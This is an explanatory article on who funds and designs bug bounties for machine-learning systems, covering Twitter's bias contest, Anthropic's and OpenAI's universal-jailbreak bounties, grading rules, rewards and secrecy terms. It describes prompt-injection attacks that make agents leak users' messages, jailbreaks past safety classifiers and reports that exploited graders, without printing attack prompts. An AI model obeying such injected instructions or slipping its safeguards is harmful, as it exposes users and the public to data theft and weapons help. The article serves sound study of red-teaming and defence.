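# Who Funds and Runs Bug Bounty Programmes for Machine-Learning Systems, and Why

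## What a bug bounty for a machine-learning system is

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for flaw reports that meet published rules. An offer may last a week, a month or years. Software companies use bug bounties to learn about security holes before criminals do. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) recounts how the practice grew out of conflict between vendors and the independent researchers who probed their products. The two sides settled on an arrangement in which the company pays the researcher and gets time to repair the fault before the public hears of it.

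Since about 2018, researchers have proposed bug bounties for machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. A reported flaw might be a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, or a tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others. A company that buys a report of a hole in its own customer database keeps much of the benefit, but a report that a model will help someone build a biological weapon mostly protects people who have never dealt with the company. If companies will not pay enough for reports of that sort, philanthropists, governments or donors worried about AI risk would have to.

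"Flaw" is a broader term than "bug". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, uses it for any condition or behaviour that lets someone or something violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw need not have hurt anyone yet, and the paper uses "incident" for cases where harm has already happened.

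### One report, from discovery to payment

Suppose a hunter (an outsider who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward) finds that hidden text on a web page can make OpenAI's browsing agent send a user's private messages to a stranger. OpenAI (2026) included this kind of attack in the scope of the Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March 2026, provided the attack works at least half the time. A scheme's scope is the list of systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for.

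SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's safety bounty follows the rules of its older security bounty, with some additions. Under those rules, which OpenAI publishes on Bugcrowd's website, hunters may test only on their own accounts and must stop at once if they come across other people's data. In return, OpenAI offers safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within the rules.

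The bug hunter files her report through Bugcrowd. According to HackerOne, a similar firm, the hunter explains in such a report what the bug is, how it affects the product and how severe it is, and lists the steps developers need to replicate it. Patrick Levermore reproduced HackerOne's description in a 2023 study of "safety bounties" for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

Staff then triage the report, which means they check it, sort it and try to reproduce the attack. OpenAI's safety and security teams share this work and can move a report from one scheme to the other. Bugcrowd's public severity scale determines the initial grade for most security findings. OpenAI can change the grade at its sole discretion, but it promises a detailed explanation when it lowers one. It promises credit only to the first person who reports a given flaw.

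According to HackerOne, a company pays the hunter once its developers have confirmed the bug, and the fix may come later. OpenAI requires hunters to keep the details secret until its security team releases them, which the team aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report.

A bug bounty has a funder, which pays the rewards and running costs, an organiser, which sets the rules and decides what to reward, and a developer, which trained the model. Often there is also a platform, which hosts the scheme, handles reports and passes on payments. One body can hold several of these roles. When OpenAI (2023) announced its first bounty, with rewards from $200 to $20,000, it was the funder, organiser and developer, and Bugcrowd was the platform. Platforms also recruit and train hunters. Bugcrowd steered less skilled hunters who came for ChatGPT into its own courses, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s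 maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. Some companies run a bounty without a platform. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 AI vendors and found 35 that did this.

The organiser of a bug bounty and the developer of the system can be different organisations. In 2024, for example, the US Department of Defense organised a contest on bias in an open-source language model. In such cases, the organiser may be unable to fix the problems that hunters find.

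### How bounties differ from red teaming, audits and prizes

The organiser of a bounty pays for in-scope findings, and usually pays nothing for a flaw that someone else has already reported. A tester on a contract or in a job earns the same whether or not they find anything. This distinction appears in a classification by the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group concerned with harm from algorithms, which is reproduced in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025).

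Red teamers normally work under contract or on salary. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws by adopting an attacker's mindset and methods. OpenAI paid invited experts to red-team GPT-4 before its release. A red team tests what its employer assigns, whereas bounty hunters choose their own targets and risk spending weeks on unpaid work. This makes a bounty cheap for the organiser and opens it to people no company would have thought to hire.

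An audit checks a developer's claims and can end in a favourable verdict. A bounty cannot really provide one, because an absence of reports may mean that the system is sound or that few capable people looked. Brundage and colleagues themselves warned that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance.

Many organisations also accept reports without paying for them. About 16% of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied ran an unpaid disclosure programme, while 40% offered a bounty and 36% had no public channel for reports. Most of those bounties covered ordinary software; only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI flaws anywhere in their policies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute distinguish "safeguard bypass bounty programmes" from "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes", Professional Security reported.

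Research prizes reward ideas. In its competition on "eliciting latent knowledge", the Alignment Research Center asked for methods of getting a model to report what it knows, and an entrant could win without finding a flaw in a system. Contests that pay for flaws are more like a standing bounty, except that the organiser divides a fixed pool among the best entries, so a valid report can earn nothing.

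### Kinds of flaw, and three hard cases

| Kind of flaw | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional security hole | An error in the software around the model that gives someone access they should not have | One customer can read another customer's files |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads, which turn it against its user | Text on a web page makes an agent send out the user's messages |
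| Jailbreak | An input that makes a model give output its developer meant it to refuse | A role-play prompt gets a chatbot to write malicious code |
| Universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works across a wide range of forbidden questions | One prompt unlocks most of a list of questions about weapons |
| Bias | A systematic error that leads to unfair outcomes | An image tool favours young, light-skinned faces |
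| Dangerous capability | An ability that could cause severe harm, whether or not anyone intended it | A model can copy itself to other computers |

The agent that leaks a user's messages is the easiest case to settle, and OpenAI pays bounties for reports of it. A prompt injection causes the leak, the user did nothing wrong, and the result is the same as if a conventional security flaw had exposed the data.

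If a user coaxes a chatbot into swearing when the developer trained it not to, that is a jailbreak and so a flaw. Yet OpenAI's 2026 scheme excludes jailbreaks that yield only rude language or facts that are easy to find with a search engine. Google, one of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' study, objected that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". A flaw may therefore not earn a bounty, and whether anyone will pay for it usually depends on whether it could hurt someone other than the tester. Policies in that study put prompt injection in scope 10 of the 14 times they addressed it, and jailbreaks 3 of 11 times.

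A hunter may get a model to carry out a dangerous task that its developer had reported it could not do. The model has not malfunctioned, but is more capable than its developer believed. This counts as a flaw only if it breaks a policy, such as a published limit on what the model may be able to do at release. Under Levermore's favoured design for Rethink Priorities, an independent body would set such thresholds and offer prizes of up to $1 million to members of the public who showed a model crossing them. He also recognised the risk that a careless hunter might send phishing emails to real people to prove the point, whereas professional evaluators run such tests in a sealed environment.

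### Why a model flaw is not an ordinary software bug

A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can rewrite it, run a test to check that the fault has gone, and keep the corrected line in the next version of the program. Each of these steps is harder when the flaw is in a machine-learning model.

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 2% of the time. Someone in triage who tries it ten times has an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of seeing it fail every time, and may well close the report. An attacker who tries it a hundred times has an 87% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's 50% rule keeps triage manageable but excludes attacks like this one. The rule is also hard to apply near the threshold, because an attack whose true success rate is exactly 50% has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten trials.

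Repair is the larger difficulty. A flaw seldom sits in a single place in a model. The developer can train the model further or put a filter in front of it, but either step may stop the prompts in the report while close variants still work. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities are often only partial and can be expensive or considerably reduce performance. A new version of a program inherits earlier repairs, but a new model trained from scratch on similar data may have the same flaw again, so somebody has to retest it. Some flaws also affect many developers' models. Longpre and colleagues point out that whoever discovers one must report it to each company separately, because the recipients do not share reports by default.

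OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its first bug bounty in April 2023, explaining in the rules that they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported the exclusion on the day of the launch. Under the rules, OpenAI pays nothing for jailbreaks or for getting the model "to say bad things to you", explain how to do bad things, or write malicious code. A problem with model output qualifies only if it also has a directly verifiable effect on the security of a service in scope. OpenAI asks people to report other model problems through an unpaid feedback form, though academic research may earn a reward "in some very limited cases".

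This argument is sound as an account of how hard models are to repair, but weaker as a reason not to pay for reports. OpenAI told hunters that its researchers would use the unpaid reports to improve the model, so the reports had some value to the company. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, had already argued in 2020 that an organiser might sensibly pay for a flaw with no ready fix, because an accurate account of a system's limits is useful to the people who use it. Other companies rarely use OpenAI's argument. When Piao and colleagues collected vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said that the behaviour was to be expected, and five said that such flaws were hard to reproduce. Only two, including OpenAI, said that they could not patch them.

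Another view, which Piao and colleagues set out alongside its rival, is that there is no deep difference. A command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, and the mechanism hardly matters. This view works well for the agent that leaks data, but it gives little help with a jailbreak that extracts weapons advice, because the company's systems and its customers' data remain secure and any victims are elsewhere.

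### The first proposals

The question of outside funding is almost as old as the idea of bounties for AI systems. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed "AI-specific exploit bounties" in an appendix of topics for research. They asked whether vendors could be expected to offer such bounties, and whether a government, a non-governmental organisation or a philanthropic source might do so where vendors were "unwilling or unable". Their example was popular machine-learning software from open-source projects and universities, so they had in mind software without a rich vendor to pay for bounties. In the same appendix, they also asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system.

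The 2020 report recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". It said that people outside a company had too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for such problems and report them. Journalists and civil society groups had been doing much of this work. The report listed what an organiser would have to settle, including rates of pay for different severities, a timetable for disclosure and ways to avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour. It said almost nothing about who should fund the bounties. In discussing auditing, it noted that somebody would have to bear the cost and named taxpayers as one possibility, but it addressed its advice on bounties only to developers.

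### Twitter's image-cropping contest, 2021

Twitter was the first company to try a bug bounty for a machine-learning system. In 2020, users complained that the tool that cropped pictures for previews favoured white faces. The tool relied on a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in an image. Twitter's analysis confirmed that the model did not treat all groups equally, and in May 2021 the company began to show many pictures uncropped.

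That summer Twitter published the model and code and invited anyone with a HackerOne account to find harms that its staff had missed. The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August, separately from Twitter's existing security bounty, and had four judges (Twitter, 2021). Entrants had to submit working code, a written case for why the harm mattered, and a proposed grade for their own entry. The judges started from a score for the type of harm, which was higher for unintended harms than for those that needed a doctored image, and adjusted it for severity, the number of people affected and several other factors. First place paid $3,500, second place and two special prizes paid $1,000 each, and third place paid $500, for a total of $7,000.

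Twitter's first algorithmic bias bounty challenge received more than 30 entries. The winner showed that the company's image-cropping model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes other entries showing that the model passed over people with white hair, favoured English over Arabic script in memes and preferred emojis with lighter skin. The company concluded that the biases were in the core model and often came from its training data, a public set of human eye-tracking records that other firms could also be using. No one patched the model, and Twitter was already moving away from this kind of cropping.

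A member of Twitter's ethics team said at the awards ceremony that identifying all these biases "would have taken us a year". In *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, an article for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril compared that estimate with the prize money, which he put at about two weeks of a software engineer's wages, and thought Twitter had clearly gained most. The estimate was off the cuff and came from someone with a stake in the contest, but even if it was much too high, Twitter paid little for the work, and the users who had raised the alarm in 2020 received nothing. It is harder to say whether a contest for a more important product would have been as good a deal. Kayser-Bril called the algorithm relatively unimportant, and the Algorithmic Justice League noted that Twitter risked little, since the faults were public and the company had partly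 withdrawn the tool. The League also criticised the scoring because extra points for the number of people affected discourage hunters from looking into harms to small groups, such as trans people.

Twitter has held no further public bias bounty. Other organisations have since run a handful of small ones.

### OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest, 2022

OpenAI ran a looser trial from 30 November 2022 to the end of December. Under the official rules of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), users submitted problematic outputs through the product's feedback form, and three OpenAI employees judged them. The judges gave equal weight to whether the feedback shed light on harms that could occur in real-world, "non-adversarial" conditions, whether it was new or deepened OpenAI's understanding of the system, and whether it suggested new ways to gather views from more people. They could award up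 to 20 prizes of $500 each, in credits for OpenAI's programming interface that winners could not exchange for cash.

OpenAI received about 1,500 entries and awarded all 20 prizes, according to Rethink Priorities. That is less than $7 in credits per entry. One researcher whose view Levermore reports felt that the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers nothing valuable that they did not already know, although the contest did produce more examples of known kinds of problem. Internal red teaming and independent audits had yielded more. Outsiders could not check this opinion because OpenAI had not published the entries. The researcher mainly blamed mistakes in how OpenAI had set up the contest, and still thought the format was worth trying again, with entrants submitting a portfolio of examples of one specific fault.

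## How a scheme is designed: scope, proof, reward, access and secrecy

The organiser of a bounty decides what counts as a success, what proof to accept, how much to pay, who may take part, and what participants may see and publish. Schemes for universal jailbreaks are the best place to compare these choices, because Anthropic and OpenAI have each run several and kept changing the terms.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened its first such scheme in August 2024. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, it offered invited hunters up to $15,000 for defeating safeguards that it had not yet released. The main safeguard was a pair of classifiers, separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. In May 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for attacks on a newer version of the classifiers (Anthropic, 2025). The ongoing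 scheme that followed, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000.

OpenAI has concentrated on biology. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who could get ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks online, to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry with a single prompt. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same rewards two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, had only five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The company seems not to have changed those terms since, although in November it raised the top reward in its general bug bounty to $172,000, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

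| Scheme | Test | Highest reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from August 2024 | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $15,000 | By invitation |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 | Open to the public |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Questions on the same four kinds of weapon | $25,000 | By invitation |
| Anthropic, ongoing | A secret set of questions on biological threats | $35,000 | By application |
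| OpenAI, July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | By application or invitation |
| OpenAI, September 2025 (GPT-5) | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | By application or invitation |
| OpenAI, April 2026 (GPT-5.5) | Five questions on biology | $25,000 | By application or invitation |
| OpenAI, ongoing since July 2026 | A preset biology challenge | $50,000 | By application |

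### What counts as a success

Both companies use a fixed list of forbidden questions, and a hunter succeeds by getting the model to answer them. Hunters therefore know in advance what would earn the reward, and the organiser can compare attacks. People who had run AI prizes told Levermore, for his Rethink Priorities study, that precise criteria attract more skilled entrants. Few experts want to spend weeks on a submission if a panel will decide only afterwards whether it deserves a reward.

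A judging panel is better at recognising harms that nobody thought to list, as Twitter's contest showed. It is also quick to set up. OpenAI's staff spent about two working days on the criteria for the ChatGPT Feedback Contest and a few more on judging. However, a panel creates uncertainty for hunters, and judges who work for the developer may not want to find much wrong. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, suggested a compromise to Levermore. A hunter would describe the problem she expected to demonstrate, and the organiser would name a price before she did the work.

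Under a capability threshold, the option Levermore preferred, a hunter earns a reward by showing that a model can do something dangerous. This is closer to the harm itself, but specialists have to write the threshold, and few hunters could show a model crossing it. The universal-jailbreak schemes avoid this difficulty because their organisers assume that the model may have dangerous knowledge and ask only whether someone can get past the safeguards.

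There is a safety argument for looking for universal jailbreaks rather than single forbidden answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, point out that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so he or she needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step. In the paper's example, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which they would not be, and a real attacker could change methods when one failed.

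Anthropic asked for a single universal jailbreak, but it also paid for methods that worked on only some of the questions. It scaled each reward to the number of questions answered, and paid out $95,000 in its first scheme although nobody found a universal jailbreak. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, was disappointed by the request for a universal jailbreak because he thought a partial method would also reveal a worrying gap.

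His objection is stronger against the later schemes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later raised its rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for attacks that answered fewer questions. OpenAI's 2025 schemes included a $10,000 prize for the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. OpenAI dropped this prize in 2026 and now pays only smaller, discretionary awards for anything short of a universal jailbreak.

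The subject matter has narrowed too. Anthropic's 2024 announcement mentioned cybersecurity along with weapons, but the ongoing scheme covers jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. OpenAI's April 2026 bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, its coding tool. A narrow scope makes triage easier and lets the company spend its money on the harm it fears most, but a hunter who gets a model to give detailed help with hacking can claim little.

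Even within one subject, the choice of questions can make a safeguard look strong or weak. In Anthropic's first scheme, over 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need to have answered. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic and OpenAI have done so in their ongoing schemes, because both keep the questions secret.

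For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI made its test easier by cutting the number of questions from ten to five. An attack with an independent 80% chance of succeeding on each question would succeed on all ten about 11% of the time and on all five about 33% of the time. But the shorter test could still be more difficult if its questions are harder. Since September 2025, a winning prompt must also work "without prompting moderation", which rules out attacks that succeed but trigger OpenAI's monitoring.

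### What proof the organiser accepts

An organiser cannot ask a hunter to build the weapon, so it has to judge the model's answers without testing them. Sharma and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this in its first scheme. Staff put each forbidden question to a version of the model with no safeguards, then had a language model list the main points in its answers as a rubric. A second language model counted how many of these points appeared in the answer a hunter had obtained. The answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

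This is fast and applies the same standard to everyone, but the grader counts points and may give a high score to an answer that would help nobody. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading rather than really defeating the classifiers. A grader can also refuse to score an answer. In the public challenge of February 2025, Anthropic used Claude as the grader, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives 0.26% as the share of submissions that would have had a different result on a rerun. The company regraded the entries of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, since an error there could have denied them a prize.

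The pass mark matters as much as the grader. Of the 113 reports in Anthropic's first scheme, nine answered more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed only half the unguarded model's detail to pass. When Sharma and colleagues required the same level of detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five. A low pass mark gives the company earlier warning and lets more hunters earn a reward. However, a hunter who has already qualified for the reward has little reason to complete a half-detailed answer, which the paper lists as a limitation. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail.

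Organisers also want reproducible proof. OpenAI's biology bounties require the prompt to work from a clean chat, so that triage staff can paste it in and test it without recreating a long conversation. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty uses the 50% success rule instead.

An organiser sometimes has to decide whether a working attack counts. In 2024, one report to Anthropic appeared to show an attack that got answers to all ten questions, but staff traced its success to an error in the software connecting the classifiers to the model. Sharma and colleagues did not count it as a universal jailbreak. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker could still have used the error.

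### How much to pay, and in what form

The best evidence on the effect of reward size comes from ordinary software. In July 2024, Google roughly tripled the top rewards in one of its bug bounties, after barely changing them since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at Google, compares the reports from before and after. The programme received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of roughly 37%, although the evidence that the higher rewards caused the overall increase was weak. The effect on the most valuable bugs was clearer. Existing hunters turned to harder targets. The number of newcomers did not grow, but a few of them were very productive.

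An organiser looking for universal jailbreaks needs a few excellent hunters, so this is an argument for high maximum rewards. Google's experience is an imperfect guide, though, because its large competitors did not change their rewards in that period, and some of the gain may have come from hunters who moved over from other companies' schemes. If every developer raised its rewards, each might gain less.

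The form of the reward is a separate choice. A single large prize attracts attention, and the organiser pays nothing if the safeguard holds. A sliding scale costs more but gives hunters a reason to hand in partial results. For safety problems, HackerOne's guide *AI Bug Bounty* recommends a fixed payment at each level of severity for producing a specified bad output, such as $250 for an image that contains blood, because many different prompts can produce the same output. For AI security flaws, it suggests minimum rewards of $200 to $5,000, and up to $10,000 for critical flaws in systems that people have already tested heavily. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, so it has an interest in generous ones.

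### What a hunter can expect to earn

A hunter's expected hourly pay is the reward multiplied by her chance of earning it, divided by the hours she works. Someone with a 1% chance of earning Anthropic's $35,000 after 100 hours of work can expect $3.50 an hour. A stronger hunter with a 5% chance of earning OpenAI's $50,000 in the same time can expect $25 an hour.

The probabilities are only examples, but 100 hours is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that hunters found four universal jailbreaks in one of Anthropic's systems after an average of 27 hours each. The only one they found in its replacement took 100 hours. Against a later version, hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total and found none. One full reward of $35,000 spread over all that work would have come to about $20 an hour. As the safeguards get better, the company has to raise its rewards to keep the hunter's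 expected pay the same.

A rule that pays only the first finder lowers a hunter's expected pay. Suppose 20 equally good hunters each have a 5% chance of beating the test. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Each is equally likely to be first, so each has about a 3.2% chance of winning, and expected pay drops from $25 an hour to $16. With 100 such hunters, it would be about $5.

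OpenAI's biology bounties had this rule until July 2026, when the announcement of the ongoing programme left out the word "first". Anthropic pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, so a second hunter can still earn the full amount with a different method but presumably gets nothing for repeating a known one. HackerOne suggests giving the first finder a bonus on top of the normal payment, which keeps some of the incentive to be quick while still paying later finders.

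The organiser's discretion lowers expected pay further. Anthropic judges reports by its "sole criteria and discretion". If the hunter who could expect $16 an hour thinks there is a 30% chance that the organiser will reject a valid attack, her expected pay falls to about $11 an hour. She cannot easily estimate that chance because she cannot see how the company treated earlier reports. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), a survey of hunters in conventional schemes, lists rewards lower than the rules promised, slow replies and unclear scope among the reasons for leaving a scheme.

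Partial rewards raise a hunter's expected earnings. If the hunter with a 1% chance of $35,000 also has a 20% chance of $5,000 for a lesser result, she can expect $13.50 an hour instead of $3.50. For most hunters, the smaller rewards matter more than the advertised maximum.

Anthropic's published totals allow a rough check on these sums. In the first scheme, the company paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, an average of about $20 an hour. Because the hours are uncertain, the true average could be between $13 and $29. Almost $3,000 of the money was for answering surveys about time spent.

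The public challenge, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, paid less. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. The company offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. The first entrant passed all eight on the sixth day, and four had done so by the end. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

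Anthropic had promised $30,000 but paid the four hunters a total of $55,000, so here its discretion worked in their favour. The extra money raised the average from $8 an hour to about $15. The other 335 or so participants earned nothing.

In HackerOne's surveys, users have repeatedly said they care more about learning new skills than about money. When Levermore wrote, fewer than 1% of the accounts on its platform had ever earned a cash reward. Hobbyists may well spend a weekend on a puzzle for nothing, but a specialist who can charge for her time is less likely to give up 100 hours unpaid.

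### Who may enter

Anthropic says it admits only selected hunters so that it can reply to submissions "with timely feedback". It also wants people it can trust. For the first scheme, it considered applicants' experience, availability and "demonstrated ethical judgment". OpenAI starts with a list of biology red-teamers it has already vetted and adds successful applicants.

Organisers have a good safety reason to vet hunters. A hunter who succeeds has a working method for getting weapons information out of a widely used model, and an organiser would not want to teach it to just anyone. The danger from the answers themselves is easier to control. For its first scheme, Anthropic chose questions whose answers would not be hazardous to share.

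The objection to selection is that it removes much of the difference between a bounty and a hired red team. A company has trouble telling in advance who will be useful. Anthropic received 800 applications in 2024 and invited 405 people, but only 183 of them became active by Sharma and colleagues' generous standard of sending at least 15 queries and having three blocked. More than half of the places went to people who hardly took part, while 395 applicants had no chance to try.

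Selected hunters spent about 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and the public found one in 3,700, but the tests were too different to show that open entry works better. The 2024 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The public challenge had eight questions, all on chemical weapons, where the earlier scheme had ten, and entrants could check each answer with an automatic grader as they went. The challenge does show that a company can open such a test to the public for a week and learn from it.

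### What hunters may see and use

Hunters can test a safeguard before or after its release. Anthropic used unreleased classifiers in 2024 and in May 2025 because early testing gives the developer time to fix flaws before real attackers can exploit them. But the released system may be quite different from the one tested, as it had to be after the 2024 prototype. In Anthropic's ongoing scheme, accepted hunters get free use of a copy of its most advanced model with the classifiers currently in operation. This tests what customers use, but the target can change while a hunter is working on it. HackerOne advises organisers to postpone non-urgent updates during a bounty for this reason.

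Free access matters to hunters because they may need thousands of attempts, but people can also use it for other purposes. Cunningham and colleagues say that Anthropic first gave out API credits, then switched to a special model that needs no credits, partly to prevent misuse. When counting attempts, they excluded users who had 5% or less of their queries blocked, because those users might have been using the free model for something else.

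An organiser must also decide how much to tell hunters. In 2024, Anthropic explained the design of its defences to them. For most of the scheme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. A criminal would get no such help and could find out whether a set of instructions worked only by following them. A safeguard is therefore more impressive if it survives when hunters get generous feedback.

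Real attackers may have other advantages, though, such as more time and better tools, so a bounty that ends without a winner is weak evidence that the safeguard is sound. Hunters in Anthropic's bounty found no universal jailbreak in one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but experts working outside the bounty found some with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Levermore considered giving selected hunters much deeper access, letting them examine a model's internal activity or train it further themselves, perhaps in a secure room at the company. He expected this to produce better findings, but it would cost more and increase the risk that someone leaks the model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers such access in the published terms of its ongoing scheme, and OpenAI's hunters need only a ChatGPT account.

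### What hunters may publish

Hunters in Anthropic's ongoing scheme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the scheme exists and that they take part. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models or the names of other participants. They may not reveal any jailbreaks either, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement for its GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. OpenAI's security bounty is much less strict, since the company aims to release details of flaws.

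Part of this secrecy is easy to defend. Anyone could use a published universal jailbreak until the developer blocked it, and close variants might work for longer. The question set needs some protection too. If it became public, a developer could train its classifiers to block those particular questions, and a good score would then be little evidence of how well they covered the rest of the subject. Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions for a later round and gave the old ones to hunters as practice material.

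There seems to be less reason for a hunter to stay silent about a jailbreak that no longer works, or for the agreement to cover nearly everything else about the scheme. In conventional security, much of a hunter's reward is reputation, because hunters can show employers their published findings. A hunter who has beaten Anthropic's classifiers can say only that she took part. If the company rejects her report, she cannot show it to anyone else for a second opinion, which makes the decision harder to challenge. She also needs permission to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness, and the public loses early warnings too.

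The restrictions apply mainly to hunters. Anthropic may use, store, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them. It has published a good deal, including the hours, payouts and success rates on which much of this account depends. OpenAI has released far less about its biology bounties. Levermore proposed that organisers should publish submissions by default, and that when judges think one is too dangerous to release, they should explain why in public. Few working biology jailbreaks would be judged safe to release, but a company could still publish how many reports it received, how many it paid for and how long the fixes took.

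## Which companies pay, and for which flaws

Most bounty programmes for universal jailbreaks admit only selected bug hunters. The bounties that AI companies open to everyone mostly cover flaws that let an attacker steal from a customer or the company. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all pay for such flaws with their own money.

| Scheme | Platform | AI flaws covered | Highest reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
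| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty | Bugcrowd | Those with a direct effect on security | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Bugcrowd | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | $7,500 (March 2026) | Public |
| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | None | Attacks on users' accounts and data through AI products, theft of models | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Public |
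| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | None | Security holes in Copilot, manipulation of its responses | $30,000 | Public |
| Meta, general bug bounty | None | Privacy and security flaws in its language models | No separate figure for AI | Public |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu | – | No bounty for jailbreaks found in July 2025 | – | – |

### OpenAI's two public bounties

OpenAI pays most for conventional security holes. The top reward in its Security Bug Bounty rose from $20,000 in 2023 to $100,000 by March 2026. Pogorelec reported that in November the company more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or another core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and only an exceptional one can earn $100,000. Bonuses, including a multiplier for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme, can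 raise that to the advertised maximum of $172,000. OpenAI also promised to top up rewards from the previous 30 days that would have been larger under the new ranges.

The Safety Bug Bounty is for problems that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI sorts most of them into three groups. The first covers agents, and includes the hijacked agent that sends out a user's messages, an agent that does something forbidden at scale on OpenAI's own website, and any other harmful action by an agent if the hunter can show that the harm is plausible and material. The second is leaks of OpenAI's secrets, such as model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning. The third is ways around account controls, such as evading a ban or bypassing measures that block automated use.

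Two of these groups mainly protect OpenAI's business. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, makes a similar point about the leaks, which have little to do with harm to users.

Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme. Its rules, which the critique quotes, describe disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", much the same reason OpenAI gave in 2023. However, OpenAI now pays for some bad behaviour by a model when the model is connected to something important, such as a user's files. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case, but they must offer a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix, which few jailbreaks have.

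Rewards for abuse and safety flaws are small compared with those for security flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a maximum of $7,500 for a consistently reproducible, high-severity flaw, and the hunter must also recommend ways to mitigate it. An exceptional security flaw can earn 13 times as much before bonuses.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

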